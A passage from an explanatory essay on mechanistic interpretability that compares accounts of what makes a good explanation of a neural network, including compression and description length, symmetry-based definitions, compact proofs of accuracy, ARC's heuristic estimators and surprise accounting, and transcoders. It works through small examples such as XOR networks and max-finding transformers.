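One can easily match the network perfectly at every layer by recording everything it does on a single input: the inputs (+1, −1, −1, +1), the activations (1, 0, 0, 1) and the output 1. This trace is even a formal proof that the network returns 1 on that input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count such a trace as an explanation, but typically a poor one, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

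Good explanations must therefore also be short. Someone who knows a pendulum's equation and starting conditions can work out its position at any time, whereas a list of random numbers has no shorter description. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't think every compression is an explanation. A zip file, for example, is shorter than the original file but usually no easier to understand.

The argument that ur-explanations exist and that researchers can find them is adapted from the "no miracles" argument in the philosophy of science. According to the original argument, the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were far from true. Similarly, it would be a remarkable coincidence if networks predicted so well without representing anything real. It would also be a coincidence if an explanation predicted the activations at every layer, and the effects of intervening on them,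 without resembling the ur-explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, which the argument does not establish. Accounts at different levels of detail can both predict well. For example, a description of the XOR network predicts well whether it uses e, f, g and h or only p and q. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the right level depends on the purpose, since guaranteeing a system's safety may take more precision than steering it. So even if the ur-explanation is unique, researchers have to decide how closely to match it.

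### Two descriptions that must agree

Gauderis and colleagues, including Ayonrinde, apply the definitions of Tull and colleagues to trained networks. They treat a model as syntax plus semantics. The syntax is a string diagram D that shows the model's parts and how they connect. The semantics is a functor ⟦·⟧ that maps each part f to the function ⟦f⟧ it computes.

An interpretation consists of two mappings into human terms. I_S describes the parts of the diagram, and I_C describes functions by what they do. They must agree on every part:

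I_S(f) = I_C(⟦f⟧)

Suppose a researcher draws neurons e and f as one box and labels it "checks whether its inputs differ". A colleague who sees only the box's function can try it on the four combinations of true and false and arrive at the same description, because it returns 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they agree. If the researcher had written "checks whether at least one input is true", the descriptions would have conflicted, because the function returns 0 when both inputs are true. Neurons g and h compute the same function of c and d, so their box must get the same description. The wiring shows which pair of inputs each box checks.

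Agreement alone doesn't make an interpretation informative, since "a mathematical function" is a correct description of every box. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require compositional faithfulness, which means that someone could use the description of each part to reconstruct its function to within a tolerance ε:

d(⟦f⟧, I_C*(I_S(f))) ≤ ε for every part f

I_C* is the reconstruction, and d measures how far apart two functions are. Someone given the explanation "checks whether its inputs differ" would reconstruct a function that returns 1 for different inputs and 0 for equal ones. If d is the largest gap on inputs of +1 and −1, the distance between this function and the neurons' function is 0. If d also covers the input a = 1.5, b = −1.5, the distance is at least 1, because the neurons give 2 there. Researchers can compare the functions on ordinary data or on data from interventions,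 but a causal claim needs the latter.

An advantage over matching layer by layer is that the parts don't have to be layers. Gauderis and colleagues also hold that if each part is faithful, so is the whole. This is true when ε is 0, but with a larger ε, small errors can grow from part to part. If ten parts in a row each double their input, and each reconstructed part adds an error of ε, the final output is off by 1,023ε.

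### Measuring an explanation in bits

Many descriptions can meet this standard, and Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest. They use the minimum description length principle, a form of Occam's razor. To send someone a set of data, one can send a hypothesis and then whatever is needed to correct its predictions. The best hypothesis is the one that makes the whole message shortest:

total length = length of hypothesis + length of corrections

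For interpretability, the data are the function that the network computes, and the hypothesis is the explanation.

A simple code, which does not come from Gauderis and colleagues, illustrates this. Suppose the message must convey the function (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) to someone who knows how many inputs and gates there are. A truth table takes 16 bits, one for each possible combination of input values.

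The alternative is to describe the gates. The tables for XOR and AND take four bits each, or 8 bits together. Marking each of the three gates as XOR or AND takes another 3 bits. The message must also specify which two wires each gate reads. The first gate can read any of 6 pairs of inputs, so specifying its pair takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. Each gate's output adds a wire, so the second gate has 10 possible pairs (3.3 bits) and the third has 15 (3.9 bits). The total is 8 + 3 + 9.8 = 20.8 bits.

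The table extends the calculation to functions that check three or four pairs of inputs and join the results with AND gates.

| Inputs | Gates | Gate tables | Gate types | Choice of pairs | Whole gate description | Truth table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 9.8 | 20.8 bits | 16 bits |
| 6 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 23.8 | 36.8 bits | 64 bits |
| 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 40.1 | 55.1 bits | 256 bits |

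With four inputs, the truth table is shorter than the gate description, although it doesn't show the network's intermediate steps. With eight inputs, the gate description is less than a quarter of the table's length, because each extra pair of inputs makes the table four times as long but adds only two gates. Stating a pattern shortens an explanation only if the pattern recurs often enough to save more length than the statement adds.

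Minimising the length of the whole message can also favour a wrong explanation. Describing the four-input function as "a XOR b" takes one gate and 6.6 bits, but it is wrong on the four inputs where a and b differ and c and d agree. There are 1,820 ways to choose four inputs out of sixteen, so identifying the exceptions takes another 10.8 bits. The total is 17.4 bits, which is less than the 20.8 bits of the correct gate description.

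Gauderis and colleagues avoid this by setting a minimum level of faithfulness first and then minimising only the length of the explanation. They can do so because researchers have the network itself, whereas a scientist with noisy data doesn't know which deviations are real.

The length of an explanation also depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues therefore split it into a cost that depends only on the model and one that varies from person to person:

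L(M, I_S) = L_rep(M) + L_int(M, I_C)

L_rep(M) = L(D) + Σ L(⟦f⟧)

L_rep, the representation complexity, is the number of bits needed to describe the wiring and the function of each distinct part. In the four-input gate description, the wiring takes 12.8 bits and the two functions take 8. L_int, the interpretation complexity, measures how hard it is to translate those functions into human terms. It is presumably lower for someone who already knows what XOR means.

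Gauderis and colleagues prove that the shortest statement of the explanation is no longer than L. Someone with the wiring, the functions and the translation can work out the explanation, so stating it takes no more bits than stating those three together.

### Making the diagram shorter

Interpretation complexity is hard to measure, so Gauderis and colleagues concentrate on reducing representation complexity. A refinement replaces a model's diagram with another that computes the same thing. It is compressive if the new diagram's representation complexity is no higher than the old one's.

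Their example is a classifier that takes 64 numbers and identifies one of two animals and one of two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire.

| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Weights | Representation complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single box | 3 | 256 | 2,096 bits |
| An intermediate result used for both animal and colour | 10 | 208 | 1,824 bits |
| The intermediate result used for the animal only | 9 | 200 | 1,744 bits |

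They say that the exact costs matter less than the direction of the change. This is true of the last step, which removes both a wire and eight weights. But the first step adds seven boxes and wires, and if each cost 55 bits instead of 16, the single box would have a slightly shorter description than the second diagram. This hand calculation is the paper's only numerical test of its ideas, and the paper reports no experiment on a trained network.

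Gauderis and colleagues also classify existing methods by how closely the new diagram must follow the old one:

- Researchers who study attention heads or neurons keep the original diagram, so they can miss mechanisms that cross its boundaries.
- A transcoder for a single layer must match that layer, so it can't capture regularities that span several layers.
- Attribution graphs, which trace influences through a replacement model, need only match the network's overall behaviour, so their parts may not correspond to any of the original parts.
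- A network trained from the start to have few connections doesn't have to match anything, but studying it does not explain an existing network.

Strictly, a refinement must preserve the function of every part of the original. In practice, Gauderis and colleagues require only that the whole model's outputs match to within a tolerance, which weakens the link to the target.

Under the looser condition, the 16-bit truth table is a valid refinement of the XOR network. The table is much shorter than the network's 25 weights and biases, which take up 200 bits at 8 bits each. It is also shorter than the gate description, which follows the network's real steps. An explanation can therefore be faithful to every part of the refined model but miss the original's mechanism. Researchers who want the mechanism must keep the strict condition or test the new parts against the original network.

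### Whether shorter means easier to understand

A refinement may also shorten the diagram by introducing parts that are harder to understand. Gauderis and colleagues' parsimony criterion covers this case. A compressive refinement of M into M′ gives an explanation that is no longer overall if and only if

L_rep(M) − L_rep(M′) ≥ L_int(M′) − L_int(M)

Representation cost must fall by at least as much as interpretation cost rises. This criterion comes from writing each side of L(M′) ≤ L(M) as the sum of its two costs and rearranging the terms. It identifies the quantities to compare but gives researchers no way to measure the interpretation costs.

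L is also only an upper bound on the explanation's length, so a refinement that lowers L from 200 bits to 100 may not shorten a 50-bit explanation.

To connect compression with human understanding, Gauderis and colleagues make an assumption about the code. A code can express a prior belief about models by giving shorter descriptions to more probable ones:

L_rep(M) = −log₂ P(M)

Gauderis and colleagues call a code comonotonic if P is chosen so that a more probable model is never harder to interpret than a less probable one. With such a code, every compressive refinement satisfies the parsimony criterion, because the interpretation cost can't rise when the representation cost falls. The proof is valid, but choosing P this way already assumes most of the conclusion.

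It is also a demanding assumption. The four-input function can be described as "both pairs differ" or as "neither pair is equal". The second description is

NOR ∘ (XNOR ⊗ XNOR)

where XNOR is true when its inputs agree and NOR is true when both of its inputs are false. It uses two types of gate, three gates and the same wiring, so it also costs exactly 20.8 bits. In a comonotonic code, two models with equal representation costs must be equally easy to interpret. If someone finds "both pairs differ" easier, the gate code is not comonotonic for that person.

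The hope that compression will help people rests on a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory optimism. In its strong form, the conjecture is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a system such as a capable neural network, given enough time and good explanations; in its weak form, it is that they can understand most of it. The conjecture would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which no human could grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the weak form essential to interpretability research but offer no argument that it is true. They also leave others to define the class of systems it covers.

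Gauderis and colleagues reply that none of their formal results assume explanatory optimism. A comonotonic code only makes compressibility rise and fall with interpretability. If a network's parts have no simpler interpretation, researchers who use such a code will discover this when they find no compressive refinement.

The reply is right that the proof holds whether or not the conjecture is true. But a failure to compress is informative only if the code is comonotonic, and researchers can't check this without measuring what people find easy to understand. With a code that merely favours sparse parts, for example, compression might succeed even when the parts mean nothing to anyone. Compression might also fail only because the researchers searched badly.

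According to Gauderis and colleagues, readers who don't believe in explanatory optimism can treat the choice of code as a hope instead of a belief. If the hope is wrong, the descriptions will only be longer than necessary. That limits the number of extra bits, but it doesn't make the resulting explanation easier to understand.

Splitting a model into simple parts could also produce an unmanageable number of them. Gauderis and colleagues cite a theorem that deep networks can efficiently approximate any function built from pieces that each depend on only a few variables, as long as the number of pieces grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Such functions include everything that a computer can compute efficiently. The eight-input function is an example, with seven gates that each take two inputs. But the theorem doesn't show that a trained network follows such a decomposition or that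 researchers can find it, and polynomial growth could still mean millions of parts.

Gauderis and colleagues want compressive refinement to complement ordinary causal abstraction, which needs a candidate algorithm in advance. A researcher would first split a network into simple parts, then use the new diagram to identify a candidate algorithm and test it with interventions. They describe their approach as compatible with *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), in which Robin Lorenz and Sean Tull formulate causal abstraction using category theory. Gauderis and colleagues also compare their strict version of refinement to a stronger form of causal abstraction in which the two models must match component by component.

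### Defining interpretability by symmetries

In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026), Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use category theory to define which models are interpretable to a particular user. A symmetry is a change that preserves something. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), a later work on the same approach, gives the example of changing a number's sign, which preserves its absolute value.

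For Barbiero and colleagues, a model is interpretable to a user if it has four such properties:

- Inference equivariance: the user can predict the model's outputs. Translating the input into the user's terms and applying her mental model gives the same result as running the model and translating its output.
- Information invariance: the model works from a summary of the input that keeps everything relevant to the output and discards the rest.
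- Concept-closure invariance: translations between the model's terms and the user's preserve meaning. Translating "black" as the French "noir" passes this test, and translating it as "un" (one) fails.
- Structural invariance: the model belongs to a class of models that the user can reason about.

The commuting diagram for inference equivariance has the same shape as the one for the XOR network, with the user's mental model in place of the algorithm. Inference equivariance alone is impractical to check, because even a 10-by-10-pixel black-and-white image has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions (about 10³⁰). Information invariance makes the check more practical by shrinking the input. The other two conditions help ensure that the translation is sound and that the user can follow the model's behavior.

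Barbiero and colleagues illustrate structural invariance with two users of a model that computes a probabilistic XOR. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are 0 or 1, and its log-odds of answering "yes" (a measure that rises with the probability) are

α(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂) + β

A student can reason only with weighted sums, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. To match the model when at most one input is 1, she needs b = β and w₁ = w₂ = α. When both inputs are 1, her sum is 2α + β, but the model outputs β. A researcher can also use the term max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Giving this term a weight of −2α corrects the error, so the model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

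Both this definition and the pragmatic view make interpretability depend on the user, but Barbiero and colleagues set conditions on the model. LIME's lists of weighted features, for instance, fail information invariance because they stay in the original input space. Sparse autoencoders fail structural invariance because their model class has no well-defined structure for a user to reason about.

Gauderis and colleagues consider the four conditions useful for designing models but hard to apply to existing networks, because those networks may not meet them. They prefer a scale that includes every model, even those nobody can interpret. They also claim that their own principles recover all four conditions, but they summarize how in only one sentence.

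That summary doesn't fully account for the student's case. Gauderis and colleagues recover structural invariance from the separation of syntax and semantics, but one can separate the two in the XOR model regardless of who uses it. Their account would have to treat the student's difficulty as high interpretation complexity, which researchers don't yet know how to measure.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) raises two further objections to the definition by symmetries. The first is that it remains unclear how violating one of the conditions would lead to specific failures in existing methods. The second is that researchers who look only for structure that humans find natural may overlook structure that affects a network's behaviour. A code designed to favour what people find easy carries a similar risk. The faithfulness threshold offers some protection, because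 an explanation that leaves out too much of a part's function will fail it, but this protection covers only the inputs the researchers chose for the comparison.

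## The view that an explanation is what shortens a proof or an estimate of performance

A short description of a network may still be of little use. Some researchers therefore judge an explanation by how much work it saves in establishing a fact about the network, such as how often the network answers correctly.

Suppose someone extends the XOR network to ten pairs of inputs, with a final neuron that adds the ten pair results and subtracts 9. Running all 4¹⁰ inputs, about a million, would prove that the network returns true exactly when all ten pairs differ. But someone who knows that separate neurons handle each pair can check four cases per pair, or 40 in all. Ten results of 0 or 1 add up to more than 9 only if all of them are 1, which completes the proof. Trained networks rarely divide into such separate parts, so a shorter proof usually proves a weaker claim.

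### Proofs about networks that find the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this trade-off on small transformers trained to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one layer with a single attention head. They trained 151 from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

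Each of their proofs consists of a program that computes a number from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The argument is short, so they measure a proof's length by how much arithmetic the program does, and its tightness by dividing the proven accuracy by the true one. At one extreme, proving that a network is right at least 0% of the time takes no work. At the other, running the network on all 64⁴ inputs (nearly 17 million) gives its exact accuracy.

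Shorter proofs that establish something useful rely on the mechanism, in which the attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Its attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one, so 50 gets about 12 times as much attention as 48. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

The "cubic" proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average of what it copies, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't do more damage than the worst of them alone. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. This leaves on the order of 64³ cases instead of 64⁴. "Sub-cubic" proofs also avoid checking every possible third number by treating all numbers well below the largest as if each were the most harmful of them.

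Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on every network and checked the approach on 604 further models with various input lengths. The table shows some of the results for four inputs.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
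| Sub-cubic, with a cruder way of combining worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The last column counts the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour after accepting the proof's assumptions about its structure. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer of them, which Gross and colleagues take as suggestive evidence that a short proof requires understanding. The cubic proof does about four million times less arithmetic than running every input, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower.

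They also tested whether a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound for proofs of the same length. Some of the sub-cubic proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. This is approximately true of every network, but some fit the assumption better than others. Bounds tended to be tighter for networks with a better fit, although even in the strategy with the clearest trend, fit accounted for only about 41% of the variation between networks.

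### Why small errors weaken the bounds

Causal scrubbing assigns values from random inputs to the unexplained parts of a network. A proof has to assume the worst possible values instead, and the worst cases for different parts may be incompatible.

For example, suppose one part of a network adds −y to the correct answer's lead over its rivals and another part adds y + z, where y runs from 0 to 63 and z from 0 to 1. The total is z, which is never negative. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gives a bound of −63 + 0 = −63, because it uses y = 63 for the first part and y = 0 for the second. The bound improves if the proof first moves y + 0.5, the average of y + z over z, from the second part to the first. The first part then adds 0.5 and the second adds at least −0.5, so the bound is 0, which is the true minimum. This rearrangement accounts for the difference between 34.9%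 and 70.2% in the table.

The rearrangement works because someone knows how the parts are related. Without that knowledge, errors add up. Suppose training has left each pair result in the ten-pair XOR network off by 0.06, some too high and some too low, and an output above 0.5 counts as true. When all ten pairs differ, the output should be 1, but if all ten errors are negative, it is 0.4 and the network wrongly answers false. A proof that uses only the size of the errors can't rule this out, so it can't certify the network on any input whose correct answer is true. Yet if each error were independently as likely to be positive as negative, the probability that all ten were negative would be only 1 in 1,024.

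Gross and colleagues had this problem with attention, which depends on a product of four matrices. Replacing the whole product with its one dominant pattern causes little error. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof established nothing. They suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't add up in practice.

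### Extensions to other networks

The networks that find the largest number have only an attention layer. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the method to a layer of ReLU neurons, in networks trained to add two numbers a and b modulo 59. Earlier researchers had worked out which waves enter and leave this layer but had only checked what it does by running every input. Yip and colleagues found that its neurons approximate an integral:

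∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where k is a frequency, c is a candidate answer and φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve, as in a school approximation of an integral. Standard results about the error of such approximations then give a useful bound on the layer's output in time proportional to its number of weights, without trying all the inputs.

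Compact proofs can also help to compare rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that combine two permutations of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had given different accounts of how such networks work. Wu and colleagues proposed a third, and wrote a program that uses it to build an idealised copy of a network. The program calculates how much the copy favours the right answer on each input and how far the real network could depart from the copy. It then returns a lower bound on accuracy that is valid even if the explanation is false, although a bad explanation can produce only a weak bound.

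Their account gave a bound of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time it takes to run every input. They could not get any nontrivial bound from the earlier accounts alone. This is evidence that the earlier accounts are incomplete, but it isn't conclusive, because someone else might find a better way to turn them into a proof.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for assessing mechanistic explanations found by other methods, because the same test rewards both accuracy and simplicity. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses proof to guarantee that a circuit matches its network. It requires the circuit's output to stay within a tolerance δ of the network's for every input in a continuous region, such as all small changes to a given image, while the rest of the network is fixed at chosen values. This guarantees behavioural faithfulness, whereas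 Gross and colleagues prove claims about the target's performance.

### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, thinks that proofs will not work for large networks. According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a proof has to account for every way the parts of a network could interact, including ways that are irrelevant to the network's behaviour. The proof must therefore often show that some structure is absent, which is hard even in pure mathematics, where nobody has proved, for instance, that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros.

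Mathematicians still expect the proportion to be a tenth, because they have no reason to think any digit is favoured. ARC wants to reason about networks in the same way. A heuristic explanation identifies some structure in a computation, and an estimator then makes a best guess, assuming there is no other structure. It treats quantities as independent unless the explanation gives a reason not to. For the ten-pair XOR network, the estimator would estimate that the errors cause a failure in one of every 1,024 cases where the answer is true. That estimate would change if someone showed that a single faulty component made all ten errors negative together, whereas a proof remains valid whatever anyone discovers later.

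ARC points out that interpretability researchers already reason this way. When they find that one neuron in an image model detects curves and feeds a later curve detector, they assume that no undiscovered "anti-curve" neuron cancels its effect. ARC also produced a heuristic explanation of the network that finds the largest of four numbers. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are.

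### Surprise accounting

An estimate can be accurate by luck, so ARC needs a way to tell good heuristic explanations from bad ones. It counts how many bits of coincidence remain:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the outcome given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation is the number of features that "just worked out" for no apparent reason, where a feature that could equally have gone either way adds one bit. The surprise of the outcome is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the actual outcome given the explanation. These two quantities correspond to a proof's length and its looseness, but both are measured in bits, so one can add them.

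ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Eight true-or-false inputs feed a top half and a bottom half. Each half has seven AND or OR gates, with NOT gates scattered among them, and a final gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it returns true on all 256 possible inputs.

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is like a coin flip, so the total surprise is 256 bits. The simplest observation is that the final gate is an OR gate, which takes one bit to specify because it could have been an AND. An OR gate returns true on three quarters of random inputs, so the surprise falls to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits.

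The NOT gates also follow a pattern. At each of the eight places where inputs enter a half, exactly one of the two halves has a NOT gate. At the seven later places, up to the final gate, the halves match. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits. Because of it, corresponding signals in the two halves tend to disagree. They start out as exact opposites, but if the AND and OR gates were random, the correlation would halve at each of three layers, from −1 to −1/8. An OR gate outputs false only when both of its inputs are false, and this correlation reduces that probability from 0.25 to 0.25 × (1 − 1/8), or about 0.219.

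Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Noticing this takes another 7 bits. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" is the same as "not A or not B", so the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One of them must be true, so the circuit always returns true.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Probability of "true" | Surprise of the outcome | Total |
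|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 0.75 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 0.781 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 1 | 0 | 23 bits |

Only the last explanation is a proof. It is also probably the best available, because ARC made the circuit by choosing the top half at random and adding a negated copy, so any further pattern would be accidental. By the same accounting, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total.

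The example also shows why good explanations may be hard to find. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to specify and lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit. Noticing only its first eight places would raise the total to 115.25 bits, because without the later places one can't tell whether the halves will agree. ARC suggests using gradient descent to find explanations with low total surprise, but a search that accepts only immediate improvements could stop at the OR gate.

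The counts depend on what one chooses to treat as random, much as description length depends on the choice of code. The OR gate counts as one bit only because ARC treats AND and OR as equally likely in advance.

### Estimating a network's average output without running it

*Competing with sampling* describes a more concrete goal that ARC set itself in 2025. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs and take the mean. ARC conjectures that a "mechanistic" estimator, which works from the network's structure, can always do at least as well in the same time if it has a suitable explanation no longer than roughly the network's list of weights. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

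ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main idea is that the estimator must not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20 bits as input, a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0, and the network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would still use 0 for the untested inputs, so its estimate would be 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001. It could estimate 1 only if given an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

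Knowing a model's structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate its performance. If an output is catastrophic only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that by sampling whole outputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, whereas estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million.

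An explanation could satisfy a careless version of the principle by stating the average output. ARC's version therefore gives the network a second input, chosen at random, and requires the estimator to be accurate on average over that input's values. An explanation of the allowed length is generally too short to list the answer for every value.

The main published result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (networks of fully connected layers) with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tracks the distribution of activations from layer to layer instead of following individual inputs. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are independent and each has a standard normal distribution, then 3x₁ + 4x₂ is normal with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average of its ReLU can then be calculated as 5/√(2π),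 or about 2.0, without running any inputs.

After a ReLU, the activations are no longer normally distributed, so errors would build up if the method treated them as normal. It therefore tracks cumulants, statistics that include the means, the covariances and, at higher orders, departures from a normal distribution. Tracking more orders takes more arithmetic but gives a better estimate if the network is wide enough.

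For a network of fixed depth with n neurons per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε is small enough and the activation functions are polynomials. They tested it on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. For the same amount of arithmetic, its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers, and about 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight, it was less accurate than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

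The method did especially well on rare events. It estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error below 30%, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples require. That many samples would nearly always contain no such event, giving an estimate of zero. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the unoptimised programs often take longer to run than sampling.

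Random networks have learned nothing, so the result doesn't yet explain any learned behaviour. ARC compares it to the base case of a proof by induction. Training can make particular high-order statistics important, and the estimator would need "advice" about which ones to track. In the inductive step, ARC hopes to update this advice every time training changes the weights. ARC has reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained final layer. In 2026 it launched a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve the estimators for random networks.

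### Explanations that nobody has to read

On this view, a proxy is a means to a bound or an estimate. A person can still describe the idealised network in a compact proof, because people devised the proofs, but may not be able to describe ARC's proxies. For example, the third-order cumulants of a single layer of 256 neurons, written out in full, fill a table of 256³ entries, or about 17 million, while the whole network with four hidden layers has only about 330,000 weights.

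ARC wants explanations in a formal language that an algorithm can use to answer questions such as how often a network would cause a catastrophe. These explanations may be as large and as incomprehensible as the network itself. One might object that this gives up on the purpose of interpretability, which is to help people understand networks. ARC replies that networks are probably too complex for a person to understand fully, so researchers who insist on readable explanations will have to settle for partial ones. ARC is in effect betting against the explanatory optimism of Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who hope that people can understand everything important about a network's behaviour.

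The reply is persuasive if the user wants a number, but less so if she doesn't yet know which question to ask, since an unreadable explanation won't help her find one. Readable proofs don't necessarily help either. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that theirs led to no qualitatively new insights about the networks.

Both approaches are difficult to scale. Gross and colleagues could feasibly run the exhaustive proof only on inputs of up to four numbers, and they suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones to deal with accumulating errors. ARC had already proposed heuristic estimates of this kind in 2022, but it still has to find explanations for networks with billions of weights. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's new executive director thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the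 explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He is hopeful because mathematicians have generally managed to explain by hand the patterns they discovered by hand, so gradient descent may be able to explain what it discovers. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

Indistinguishability obfuscation, which most cryptographers believe is possible, poses a theoretical obstacle too. It scrambles programs so that, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can feasibly tell which of them a scrambled version came from. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, studying the weights would be hopeless in the worst case. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at ARC, proposes watching the training process instead and recording each piece of structure as it appears. ARC would accept doubling the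 cost of training to do this.

The estimators also need a mathematical description of the inputs, and nobody has one for the questions people ask a chatbot. The same researcher proposes learning about those inputs from samples. He reasons that training may have shaped a network to look good to its developers, but nothing has shaped the world to do so. He concedes that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case where an estimator must account for learned structure, and says that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

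## Does a close fit show that the proxy uses the target's mechanism?

A compact proof gives a valid bound on a network's accuracy even if the explanation behind it is false. Researchers who want to know how a language model reaches its answers need the explanation to be true, because they read the proxy's steps as the model's own. Many of them study replacement models, in which trained components that are easier to read replace some of the originals. Training rewards these components for matching the outputs of the parts they replace and for keeping most of their own neurons inactive, but not directly for taking the same steps.

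### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

Alongside its attention heads, each layer of a transformer typically contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position in the text separately. MLPs are hard to read because many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things. A transcoder is a wider network that learns to turn an MLP's input into its output while keeping most of its own neurons, called features, at zero. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders of the form

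z(x) = ReLU(Wx + b)

T(x) = Vz(x) + c

where x is the MLP's input, z(x) lists the features' activations and T(x) is the transcoder's output. Each row of W determines what activates a feature, and the matching column of V determines what that feature adds to the residual stream. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖M(x) − T(x)‖² + λ · (sum of the activations in z(x))

where M(x) is the MLP's real output. The first term measures misfit and the second penalises activity, with λ setting the balance between them.

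The main advantage is that the direct effect of one feature on a later one at the same position is easy to calculate. It equals the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a fixed number that depends only on the weights. Dunefsky and colleagues could therefore learn about a feature without running the model on any text. For example, the weights of one feature in GPT-2 small, an early language model, gave the highest scores to fragments such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggests the feature responds to Polish surnames.

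Sparse autoencoders describe what a network represents at one point. A transcoder is also meant to describe how the network computes one set of activations from another. Olah writes that he underappreciated how radical this change was. An autoencoder with readable, accurate features can make a computation awkward to follow, but a transcoder with such features can produce the right output by a different mechanism from the network's.

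Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the paper that introduced Anthropic's method, used cross-layer transcoders. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If aₖ lists the activations of the features that read from layer k, the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷₗ = sum over k ≤ ℓ of V(k→ℓ) aₖ

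All the layers train together, on the loss

sum over layers of ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖² + λ · sum over features of tanh(c · ‖Vᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

where yₗ is the real MLP output, aᵢ is the activation of feature i, and Vᵢ joins all its output weights, for every layer it writes to, into one long vector. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty comes close to counting active features.

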